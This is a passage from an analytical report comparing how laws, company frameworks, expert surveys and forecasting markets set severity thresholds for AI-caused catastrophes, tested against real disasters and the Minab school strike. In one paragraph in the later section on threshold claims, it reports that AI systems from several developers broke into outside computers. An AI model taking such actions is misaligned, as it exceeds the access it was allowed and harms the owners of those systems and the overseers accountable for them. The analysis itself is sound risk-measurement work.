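OpenAI's definition clearly covers only the epidemic, while the catastrophic level used by MIT and the University of Queensland clearly covers only the $150 billion outage. The MIT and Queensland scale rates the epidemic "severe", one level lower, because neither half a million deaths nor $5 billion of damage reaches the catastrophic level.

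This is the hardest result in the table to defend. The outage is the worse event only if

500,000 × v + $5 billion < $150 billion, which means v < $290,000 per death

That is less than a third of the average value of a statistical life that the OECD gives for low- and middle-income countries, and about a fiftieth of the value the US Department of Transportation uses.

In a rich country, an epidemic this deadly would probably cost more than $5 billion, as long as lost output counts as damage. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that puts the total loss from COVID-19 in the United States at about $26 million per death. At even a hundredth of that rate, the epidemic would cost about $128 billion and reach the catastrophic level through its economic damage.

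The money column works worst in poor countries, where people have the least to lose. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the government and its international partners put damage and losses at about $8 billion. The government's death toll was 316,000, although other estimates are much lower. Those figures make the earthquake "severe" in both columns of the MIT and Queensland scale. A scale with a million-death limit therefore relies on its money column to catch most mass-death disasters, and can miss those in poor countries.

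The outages could also reach the top level without costing $100 billion. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article about the expert survey, lists "continental-scale infrastructure collapse" among the ways to qualify. In April 2025 a blackout cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal for much of a day, and Spain's main employers' federation estimated the cost at about €1.6 billion. A wider and longer blackout could count as catastrophic for infrastructure while its financial cost was only "severe". The $20 billion outage misses the top level because it stops businesses without taking down the power grids of several countries.

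### Real disasters as a guide to scale

None of the following events was an AI disaster, but they give an idea of how large the limits are.

Lion Air lost a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines lost another in 2019. In both crashes, the MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, including compensation to airlines and higher production costs.

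Russian military hackers released the malicious software NotPetya in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread to companies around the world and wiped their computers. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the White House had assessed the damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

Parametrix estimated that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses, including $1.94 billion for healthcare companies and $1.15 billion for banks.

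| Event | Deaths | Money | SB 53 | Sum at $10 million per death | Institute's "harm event" | OpenAI, "severe harm" | MIT and Queensland, "catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air crash | 189 | one aircraft | yes | yes ($1.9 billion) | yes | no | no |
| Ethiopian Airlines crash | 157 | one aircraft | yes | yes ($1.6 billion) | yes | no | no |
| Both crashes and the grounding | 346 | $18.6 billion | yes | yes ($22 billion) | yes | no | no |
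| NotPetya | none known | over $10 billion | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| CrowdStrike outage | none known | $5.4 billion or more | unclear | yes | no | no | no |

NotPetya is often called the most expensive cyberattack in history, but it would have to be about ten times as costly to reach the institute's limit and twenty times to reach OpenAI's. A single airliner crash easily meets the institute's limit. SB 53 treats NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage differently mainly because of the type of damage, not its size. NotPetya permanently destroyed data, which is easier to call a loss of property than computers failing to start for a few days.

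The entry "none known" for the CrowdStrike outage does not rule out deaths that nobody noticed. Researchers at the University of California San Diego reported in 2025 that at least 759 American hospitals had network disruptions that day, and more than 200 of them lost services directly linked to patient care. If 50 patients died as a result, the outage was a harm event by the institute's definition, even though its financial cost was only about a twentieth of the money limit.

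Counting the two 737 MAX crashes as one incident doesn't change which thresholds they meet. Each crash exceeds the lower thresholds by itself, and the two together are far below the higher ones. Grouping would matter for a series of smaller accidents, such as six with ten deaths each.

The cost of the grounding is harder to assign to one crash. Regulators grounded the planes after the second crash, so a rule that counts each incident separately might add the whole $18.6 billion to that crash. But they acted because the two crashes looked alike, and most of the money went toward preventing a third.

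*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that would avoid the difficulty. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause. Under this rule, the crashes and the grounding would count as one incident, and so would the six smaller accidents. SB 53 has no such provision. A developer could easily read its limit to "a single incident" as ruling out combining accidents with one cause, though the wording doesn't clearly do so.

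### Claims that AI has already crossed a threshold

The strongest candidate so far is an American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gives a range of 150 to 175 deaths from different reports. A United Nations mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

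The exact death count hardly matters for severity. Every figure in the range is above the limits set by SB 53 and the institute, and the deaths alone come to between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion at $10 million each. But every figure is well below the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition.

People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Iran school strike. The American military plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, which is built on Palantir technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the system cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Semafor's sources blamed people who worked from outdated information, although satellite images showed that walls and a separate entrance had been added to the site. Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026) also cites leaks suggesting that human negligence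 played a major role, including officials who ignored warnings.

Bloomberg's later reporting gives AI a larger role. According to EconoTimes's summary, Maven recommended the school site as a target. Erfan relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review, which listed overreliance on AI as a cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its findings.

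So the strike is large enough for several of the rules, but might fail all of them on cause:

- Under SB 53, the strike would probably count only if a frontier model had acted without meaningful human oversight. If Petraeus is right, that condition isn't met. The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", according to AGORA's copy. That exclusion is itself open to argument here, because the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.
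- The smaller Metaculus question asks about an "AI malfunction". Software that correctly processed an outdated record arguably didn't malfunction.
- Manifold's $1 billion question lists an unintended strike by AI-led military hardware as an example that would count, provided that it wouldn't have happened if people had directed it manually. That condition is hard to meet. The legal scholar Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan, one of which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015.

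The creator of the Manifold question has also said that an incident would clearly count if people failed to check on an AI system as often as they were supposed to. That would favor resolving the question as yes if the Pentagon review is right about overreliance. If a year has a borderline event and no clear one, the creator plans to resolve that year as N/A, which cancels the bets. Minab could easily lead to that result for 2026. One trader objected that this policy would take back profits people had already made, and suggested resolving to a percentage instead. The creator was willing to consider 50% but thought a finer estimate of AI's share would be too subjective.

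The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey from May 19 to June 10, 2026, about three months after the strike. Participants did not give a probability close to 100%, as they would have if they had thought that Minab met the definition and that past events counted. But most of the reporting that stressed AI's role came out later, and participants did rank military systems just behind infrastructure errors and cyberattacks as a likely source of the first harm event.

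Reason claims more broadly that AI is already killing people in several wars. The American military used AI to select more than 1,000 targets in the opening attack on Iran. In a documentary shown at Venice in 2026, Israeli intelligence officers describe using AI to find and kill people in Gaza, which the Israeli military denies. Added together, deaths from strikes like these might reach the thousands in OpenAI's definition. But most of the thresholds cover single incidents, and in most of these strikes the weapons did what their operators wanted.

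Other claims have much less evidence. On Manifold's question, one commenter wrote "Already has" but didn't name an event when someone asked. No evidence supported the suggestion that a chatbot might have written CrowdStrike's faulty code. The theft of $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 far exceeded $1 billion, so a dispute about it would mostly concern AI's role.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI systems had broken into outside computers, according to Reason. These were failures of control, but there are no reports that they killed anyone or caused losses anywhere near $1 billion. Manifold's market *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* uses a $100 million threshold for 2026 and was still open in May.

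Two related Metaculus questions have resolved to no. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The other asked whether a major cyberattack would use large language models in an important way before 2025. Both Metaculus questions about AI malfunctions were still open in November 2025.

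### Which threats each design favours

Comparing the epidemic with the larger outage can show what each rule weights most. Each score in the table is the event's deaths divided by the death limit or its damage divided by the damage limit, whichever is larger. An event counts if it scores 1 or more. The OpenAI scores use 2,000 for "thousands" and $200 billion for "hundreds of billions."

| Rule | Epidemic | $150 billion outage | Epidemic's score divided by the outage's |
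|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's "harm event" | 10,000 | 1.5 | about 6,700 |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | 250 | 0.75 | about 330 |
| SB 53, if lost business counts | 10,000 | 150 | about 67 |
| Sum at $10 million per death | about 5,000 | 150 | about 33 |
| MIT and Queensland, "catastrophic" | 0.5 | 1.5 | about 0.33 |

For the four either-or thresholds, the last column is the implied exchange rate divided by $300,000 (the outage's cost divided by the epidemic's deaths). The higher the implied exchange rate, the more weight a threshold gives to biological and chemical threats relative to cyberattacks and financial losses. A deaths-only threshold is the extreme case, because the outage always scores zero.

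Only the MIT and Queensland scale ranks the outage above the epidemic. The tilt in the other direction is strongest in the institute's rule.

The epidemic also scores higher under the other rules, but that doesn't make them biased, because most people would agree that half a million deaths are far worse than a $150 billion loss. Someone who values a death at $10 million would consider the epidemic about 33 times as bad as the loss, which is about a tenth of OpenAI's ratio.

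### Reporting duties and company safeguards

SB 53's limits are low enough for a reporting law to catch most of the sudden disasters in the two tables. Its main weakness is its handling of outages, which legislators could fix by adding lost income to the definition or by using measures like DORA's. According to Gomez and colleagues, DORA's measures include the share of a firm's users affected, whether the disruption lasts more than 24 hours, and whether it reaches two or more EU countries. A company can usually establish these facts within a day or two, long before anyone knows whether the cost passed $1 billion. DORA's financial limit is only €100,000, which would be far too low for a definition of catastrophe but works well for deciding which incidents firms should report to a supervisor.

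Gomez and colleagues tested their own reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and variations of them. On a graded scale, two incidents scored at the middle level in several categories but reached "severe" in none, although regulators treated both as severe. One was a wave of sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour, and the other was psychological harm to chatbot users. As with the explosion, several moderate harms don't count as a large one unless a rule combines them.

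Adding up the harm in dollars wouldn't necessarily help, because it would require putting a price on psychological harm. It also wouldn't help with ongoing harms. For those, Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal range and requiring a report when the rate rises above it, much as banks monitor fraud.

Biological threats need to be reported before they cause harm. By the time an engineered disease has killed 51 people, it may be too late to contain it. The World Health Organization requires countries to report a single case of smallpox for this reason. Gomez and colleagues would likewise require an immediate report when an AI model helps someone with a biological or chemical weapon, even if nobody has been hurt. SB 53 calls for developers to assess that risk in advance, but a foiled attack causes no deaths or damage, so it wouldn't meet the law's severity threshold for an incident report,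 and changing the number of deaths or dollars wouldn't fix that.

Safeguards are different because a company has limited staff and must choose which threats to work on first. OpenAI's limits for severe harm put engineered diseases far above the line and nearly every cyberattack below it. At $10 million per death, 2,000 deaths equal $20 billion, so a money limit of $20 billion would treat the two kinds of threat more evenly. The smaller outage would then just qualify, but NotPetya wouldn't unless its true cost was about twice the White House estimate.

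The effect on OpenAI's safeguards might be small, since the company already treats cyberattacks as a main category of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into tiers by what they can do. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Applying that test doesn't require estimating the cost of an attack. The framework also covers election interference, which might never kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The severity threshold matters most for threats that don't yet have a category, because a company has to judge how bad they could get before deciding whether to test for them.

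## How the choice of threshold moves forecasts

Published forecasts of an AI catastrophe run from less than 1% to 80%. Part of that spread comes from different severity thresholds, since a disaster that kills 50 people is much more likely than one that kills a tenth of humanity. But the forecasts also differ in their deadlines, which disasters count as caused by AI, and who made them, and these differences sometimes matter more than the threshold.

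### One panel, two thresholds

The best comparison comes from a survey in which the same people made forecasts for two thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from May 19 to June 10, 2026, with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer repeated surveys over three years (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

The lower threshold was at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would reach it before the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

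The higher threshold was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For this one the institute described two possible futures. If AI progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. If it is rapid, AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
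|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Going from the lower threshold to the higher one therefore divides the experts' probability for 2050 by somewhere between 12 and 62, while the number of deaths required rises from 50 to about 830 million. Ignoring the money limit, and assuming each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the probability by the same proportion, that cut is only 29% to 44%. These experts seem to think that if AI can cause a disaster at all, it could cause a very large one.

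Averaging the slow and rapid forecasts into a single number requires a probability for each scenario. In an earlier LEAP survey, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. That is a forecast of the panel's opinions, not a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute reworded its report after readers objected that it confused the two.

The kinds of event that forecasters expected to cross the lower threshold don't show whether they had the death limit or the economic damage limit in mind. Military strikes and transport accidents would probably reach 50 deaths first, but cyberattacks and infrastructure errors, which forecasters named most often, could plausibly reach either limit first.

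The threshold also affects which group looks more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament ran from June to October 2022 (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). Its superforecasters were much less worried than its experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. On LEAP's lower threshold, superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts. The surveys are four years apart and involved different panels, so this comparison is only suggestive. The reversal would make sense if both groups expected serious accidents and disagreed mainly about whether one could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity.

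### How much the $100 billion limit explains

The "catastrophic" level in the survey from MIT and the University of Queensland, which a million deaths or $100 billion of losses can reach, lies between LEAP's two thresholds. Saeri and colleagues collected the ratings between September and November 2025. If governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts thought, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by late 2030. For the five risks with the highest average severity, the chances were:

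- 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities
- 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks
- 18.0% for the centralisation of power
- 16.6% for competition between developers
- 12.8% for false information

These numbers are much higher than the 0.08% to 1% that LEAP's experts gave for a catastrophe by 2030. The money limit is probably one reason, because $100 billion in damage is much easier to reach than a million deaths.

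Some experts' written comments support this. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast. Another applied the same yearly figure to cyberattacks involving AI. A third doubted that all the money in the world could keep the cost of false information below $100 billion over five years.

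Another expert thought this made the question badly flawed. If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, their lost wages would total $100 billion, which would count as catastrophic harm even if AI made society better off overall.

If most experts had reasoned like this, the survey's estimate for fraud would have been close to 100%. LEAP's median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even if AI progress is slow. On that path the running total would pass $100 billion in 2029, though AI would have caused only part of it. Yet the survey put the chance of catastrophe from fraud and scams below 10% in its second scenario, in which governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. Those precautions lowered the chance by at most about 10 percentage points for any risk, so the estimate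 for fraud can't have been much above 20% without them.

A few experts could still have had a big effect, because the survey reports averages. Seventy-one experts claimed expertise in false information. If they all rated it and five put the chance of catastrophe at 100%, those five would contribute 7 of the 12.8 percentage points. Without them, the average of the other 66 would be about 6%, and false information would drop off the list of 18. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

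The money limit explains the risks at the top less well, because the experts' examples for them center on deaths. In their comments on dangerous capabilities and on AI that pursues its own goals, experts wrote about biological weapons, drone warfare and a virus escaping from an automated laboratory. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because of autonomous weapons that might threaten people far from the battlefield. Weapons and cyberattacks are harder to interpret because the survey treats them as one risk, so the 21.0% figure covers both weapons, which mainly kill people, and cyberattacks, which mainly cause economic damage.

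The $100 billion threshold could therefore explain why some of the 18 risks exceeded 10%, but probably not why the highest reached about 20%. The published data don't show its exact effect, because each expert spread 100 percentage points over the five levels for each risk as a whole, without saying which column they had in mind.

### What the forecasting sites give

Metaculus has two questions about AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2031, with different thresholds. In January 2025, forecasters gave an 80% chance of reaching the threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December 2024, they gave a 25% chance of reaching the threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. By autumn 2025, the first forecast was still 80% and the second had risen to 40%, according to the sidebar of an older question by dschwarz and will_aldred.

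In late October 2025, the Manifold question that counts each death as $10 million toward a total of $1 billion stood at 25% for the end of 2026, 54% for 2028 and 71% for 2030. Another Manifold question, about a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030, stood at 32% in early 2025.

Forecasts that count only deaths are lower. In October 2024, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 10% chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years. In February 2026, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* stood at 3% for 2030 and a cumulative 10% for 2035.

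| Threshold | Deadline | Forecast | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1 billion | end of 2031 | 80% | Metaculus, 141 forecasters, autumn 2025 |
| $1 billion, counting a death as $10 million | end of 2030 | 71% | Manifold, 71 traders, October 2025 |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | end of 2050 | 62% (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | end of 2031 | 40% | Metaculus, 41 forecasters, autumn 2025 |
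| 1 million deaths or $100 billion | end of 2029 | 32% | Manifold, early 2025 |
| 1 million deaths in one year | late 2034 | 10% | Samotsvety, October 2024 |
| 1 million deaths from rogue AI | 2030 | 3% | Manifold, 8 traders, February 2026 |
| 10% of humanity | 2050 | 1% to 5% (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 |

The probabilities generally fall as the limits rise. In the rows about a million deaths, the chance is 32% with the $100 billion limit and 3% without it, but the gap can't be attributed to the limit alone because almost everything else about the two questions differs too.

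### Why the threshold isn't the whole explanation

Some pairs of forecasts are in the wrong order. LEAP's threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the larger Metaculus threshold is 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Any event that meets the Metaculus threshold also meets LEAP's, so LEAP's forecast for the same date should be higher.

LEAP's experts thought that if an event over their threshold happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of such an event by 2050 gives about 16%, compared with 40% on Metaculus. Even if the experts meant one in four as the overall chance by 2031, their forecast is still well below Metaculus's. The difference in severity thresholds can't explain this gap, because it would make LEAP's forecast the higher one.

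The rules about causation don't easily explain the difference between the forecasts either. Metaculus requires an AI malfunction, while LEAP's question covers AI-driven events more generally, and its forecasters mentioned deliberate attacks. The remaining explanation is that the two groups have different opinions, perhaps because the 41 people who chose to answer the Metaculus question are unusually worried about AI.

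Forecasts about the loss of 10% of humanity show a similar mismatch. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 33% chance that the population would fall by a tenth within a five-year period this century. In October 2024, the 368 people who answered Tamay Besiroglu's follow-up question gave a 35% chance that AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 12%, which is above the 2% to 10% from LEAP's experts, even though a fall in population is harder to reach than the same number of deaths.

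#### Deadlines and dates

The gap between the 80% on Metaculus and the 71% on Manifold could be due entirely to the Metaculus deadline being a year later. Manifold's figure was 9 points higher for a 2030 deadline than for a 2029 one.

Forecasts also change when the threshold stays the same. The forecast on the larger Metaculus question rose by 15 points in less than a year, though only four more people had joined it. On the $1 billion question, the probability Manifold traders gave for the end of 2026 fell from 34% in July 2025 to 25% three months later, while their probability for 2029 rose from 55% to 62%.

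An unclear deadline can reverse a comparison between thresholds. On a question written by Nicholas Carlini, Manifold traders in December 2025 gave a 35% chance that an AI system would cause at least 100 deaths or $100 million of damage within three days "by 2027". Two months earlier, the $1 billion question was at 25% for the end of 2026 and 45% for the end of 2027. The question with the lower damage threshold therefore has the higher forecast if "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, but the lower forecast if it means by the end of that year.

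#### Rules about causation

The Metaculus question about 100 deaths began as a draft in the online discussion *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*. The draft covered any event "precipitated by AI". The final version kept the same numbers in the threshold but narrowed the cause to "AI malfunction", which excludes attacks in which the AI did what its user wanted.

Metaculus also excludes disasters that happen because people neglected to monitor an AI system, but the creator of Manifold's $1 billion question would count them. If an unsupervised AI system caused a factory explosion that killed 150 people, the Manifold question could resolve to yes and the Metaculus question to no.

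War is a bigger source of confusion. Samotsvety's forecasters ranged from 1% to 40%, and some weren't sure whether wars caused by AI counted. One forecaster, who assumed that wars fought with AI did count, gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. The forecaster put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

Without AI-powered wars, both conditional figures would presumably be lower. Manifold's question about rogue AI is much stricter, because the system has to act in a way its operators couldn't reasonably have predicted. The question that stood at 32% counts deliberate misuse and military use. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between 32% and 3%.

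A causation rule can also be unusually loose. Manifold has a question about whether people will blame AI for at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035. In December 2025 its creator said that deaths from self-driving cars would count cumulatively, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. A high forecast might therefore reflect only an expectation that many self-driving cars will be on the road.

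#### Thin markets and different averages

In early 2025, Manifold traders gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. These forecasts can't both be right, since any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, and nobody had corrected the prices. The one-point error is small, but it shows that traders had put little effort into making the prices consistent. The question about rogue AI has eight traders and Carlini's has three, so one trader changing their mind could move either forecast a lot.

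The method used to combine individual forecasts also changes the result. Six of Samotsvety's forecasters gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40% for AI. The ordinary average is 17%, the median is 13%, and the group's own method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives just under 10%. The MIT and Queensland survey reports ordinary averages, while LEAP reports medians. A few very high forecasts will usually pull the ordinary average above the median.

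### What an either-or forecast conceals

Let A mean that some AI-driven event kills at least 50 people before the deadline, and B that some such event does at least $100 billion of damage. Then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term prevents double counting. It covers a single disaster that passes both limits, and two separate disasters that each pass a different one. LEAP's published result gives only the left side.

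Suppose two forecasters both answer 60%. The first expects drone strikes and aircraft crashes. The second expects attacks on banks and cloud services.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| P(A): at least 50 deaths | 58% | 15% |
| P(B): at least $100 billion | 7% | 55% |
| P(A and B) | 5% | 10% |
| P(A or B) | 60% | 60% |

Suppose two forecasters both answer 60% to a question that counts either a set number of deaths or $100 billion in damage. On a deaths-only question, the first would answer 58% and the second 15%. If the damage threshold fell to $1 billion, the second might go up to 90%, because smaller attacks on banks are much more common, while the first might only go up to 65%. A government that saw only the two answers of 60% would think the forecasters agreed, though the first would want it to spend money on aviation safety and the second on cybersecurity.

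The experts' 62% only loosely limits the chance of 50 deaths and the chance of the economic damage. The two must add up to at least 62%, so for anyone who gave that answer, at least one of them is 31% or more. The chance of 50 deaths could still be anything from zero to 62%. Zero is absurd, given how many deadly accidents forecasters had in mind, but the survey results don't distinguish between 30% and 60%.

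The problem gets worse with more alternatives. The MIT and Queensland survey has 18 risks that each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each had exactly 10% and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the risks overlapped completely, their combined probability would be no higher than that of the most likely risk, roughly 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring it from their results because the outcomes are probably correlated.

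### A survey that would isolate the threshold

Researchers could measure the effect of the threshold directly by asking the same people about deaths, damage and both, while keeping the causation rule, the deadline and the definition of a single event the same. LEAP would suit this well because its members already answer repeated surveys. A deadline of 2035 would be better than 2050 because people could check the forecasts sooner.

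Each participant would give three probabilities: that some event will kill at least 50 people, that some event will do at least $100 billion of damage, and that both will happen. Researchers would have to specify whether two different events can satisfy the last condition. They could then calculate each person's probability that at least one threshold will be met by adding the first two probabilities and subtracting the third.

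Forecasts for deaths and damage would need to be combined separately for each person before taking a median, because the formula for combining them doesn't hold for medians. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% for deaths and zero for damage, a second gives the reverse, and a third gives zero for both. The median is zero for both deaths and damage, but the median forecast for at least one of the two is 60%.

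It would also help to ask a random half of the panel the either-or question first. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in 1994 that people tend to give an event a higher total probability when someone breaks it into parts. If the half that starts with the either-or question gives lower probabilities, some of the threshold's apparent effect comes from how the survey asked about it.

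If the median forecast is 62% for crossing either limit and 58% for deaths alone, the question is effectively a deaths-only threshold because the $100 billion limit adds so little. If the deaths-only figure is 30%, more than half of the 62% depends on economic damage. Researchers could repeat the questions with limits of $1 billion and $10 billion to find where economic damage starts to account for most of the forecast.

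A further question could test the summed threshold by comparing it with an either-or rule. The either-or rule would count events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the summed rule would count events whose damage plus $10 million per death comes to at least $1 billion. The summed forecast should be only slightly higher than the either-or forecast, because the two rules disagree only about events with totals between $1 billion and $2 billion. A large gap would suggest that participants hadn't understood the questions.

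The MIT and Queensland survey would need a smaller change. After giving a probability for the catastrophic level, each expert could say how much of that probability comes from deaths, from financial loss and from each of the other columns. An expert who thought scams had already passed $100 billion would then attribute nearly all of it to financial loss, and readers could decide whether to count that share.
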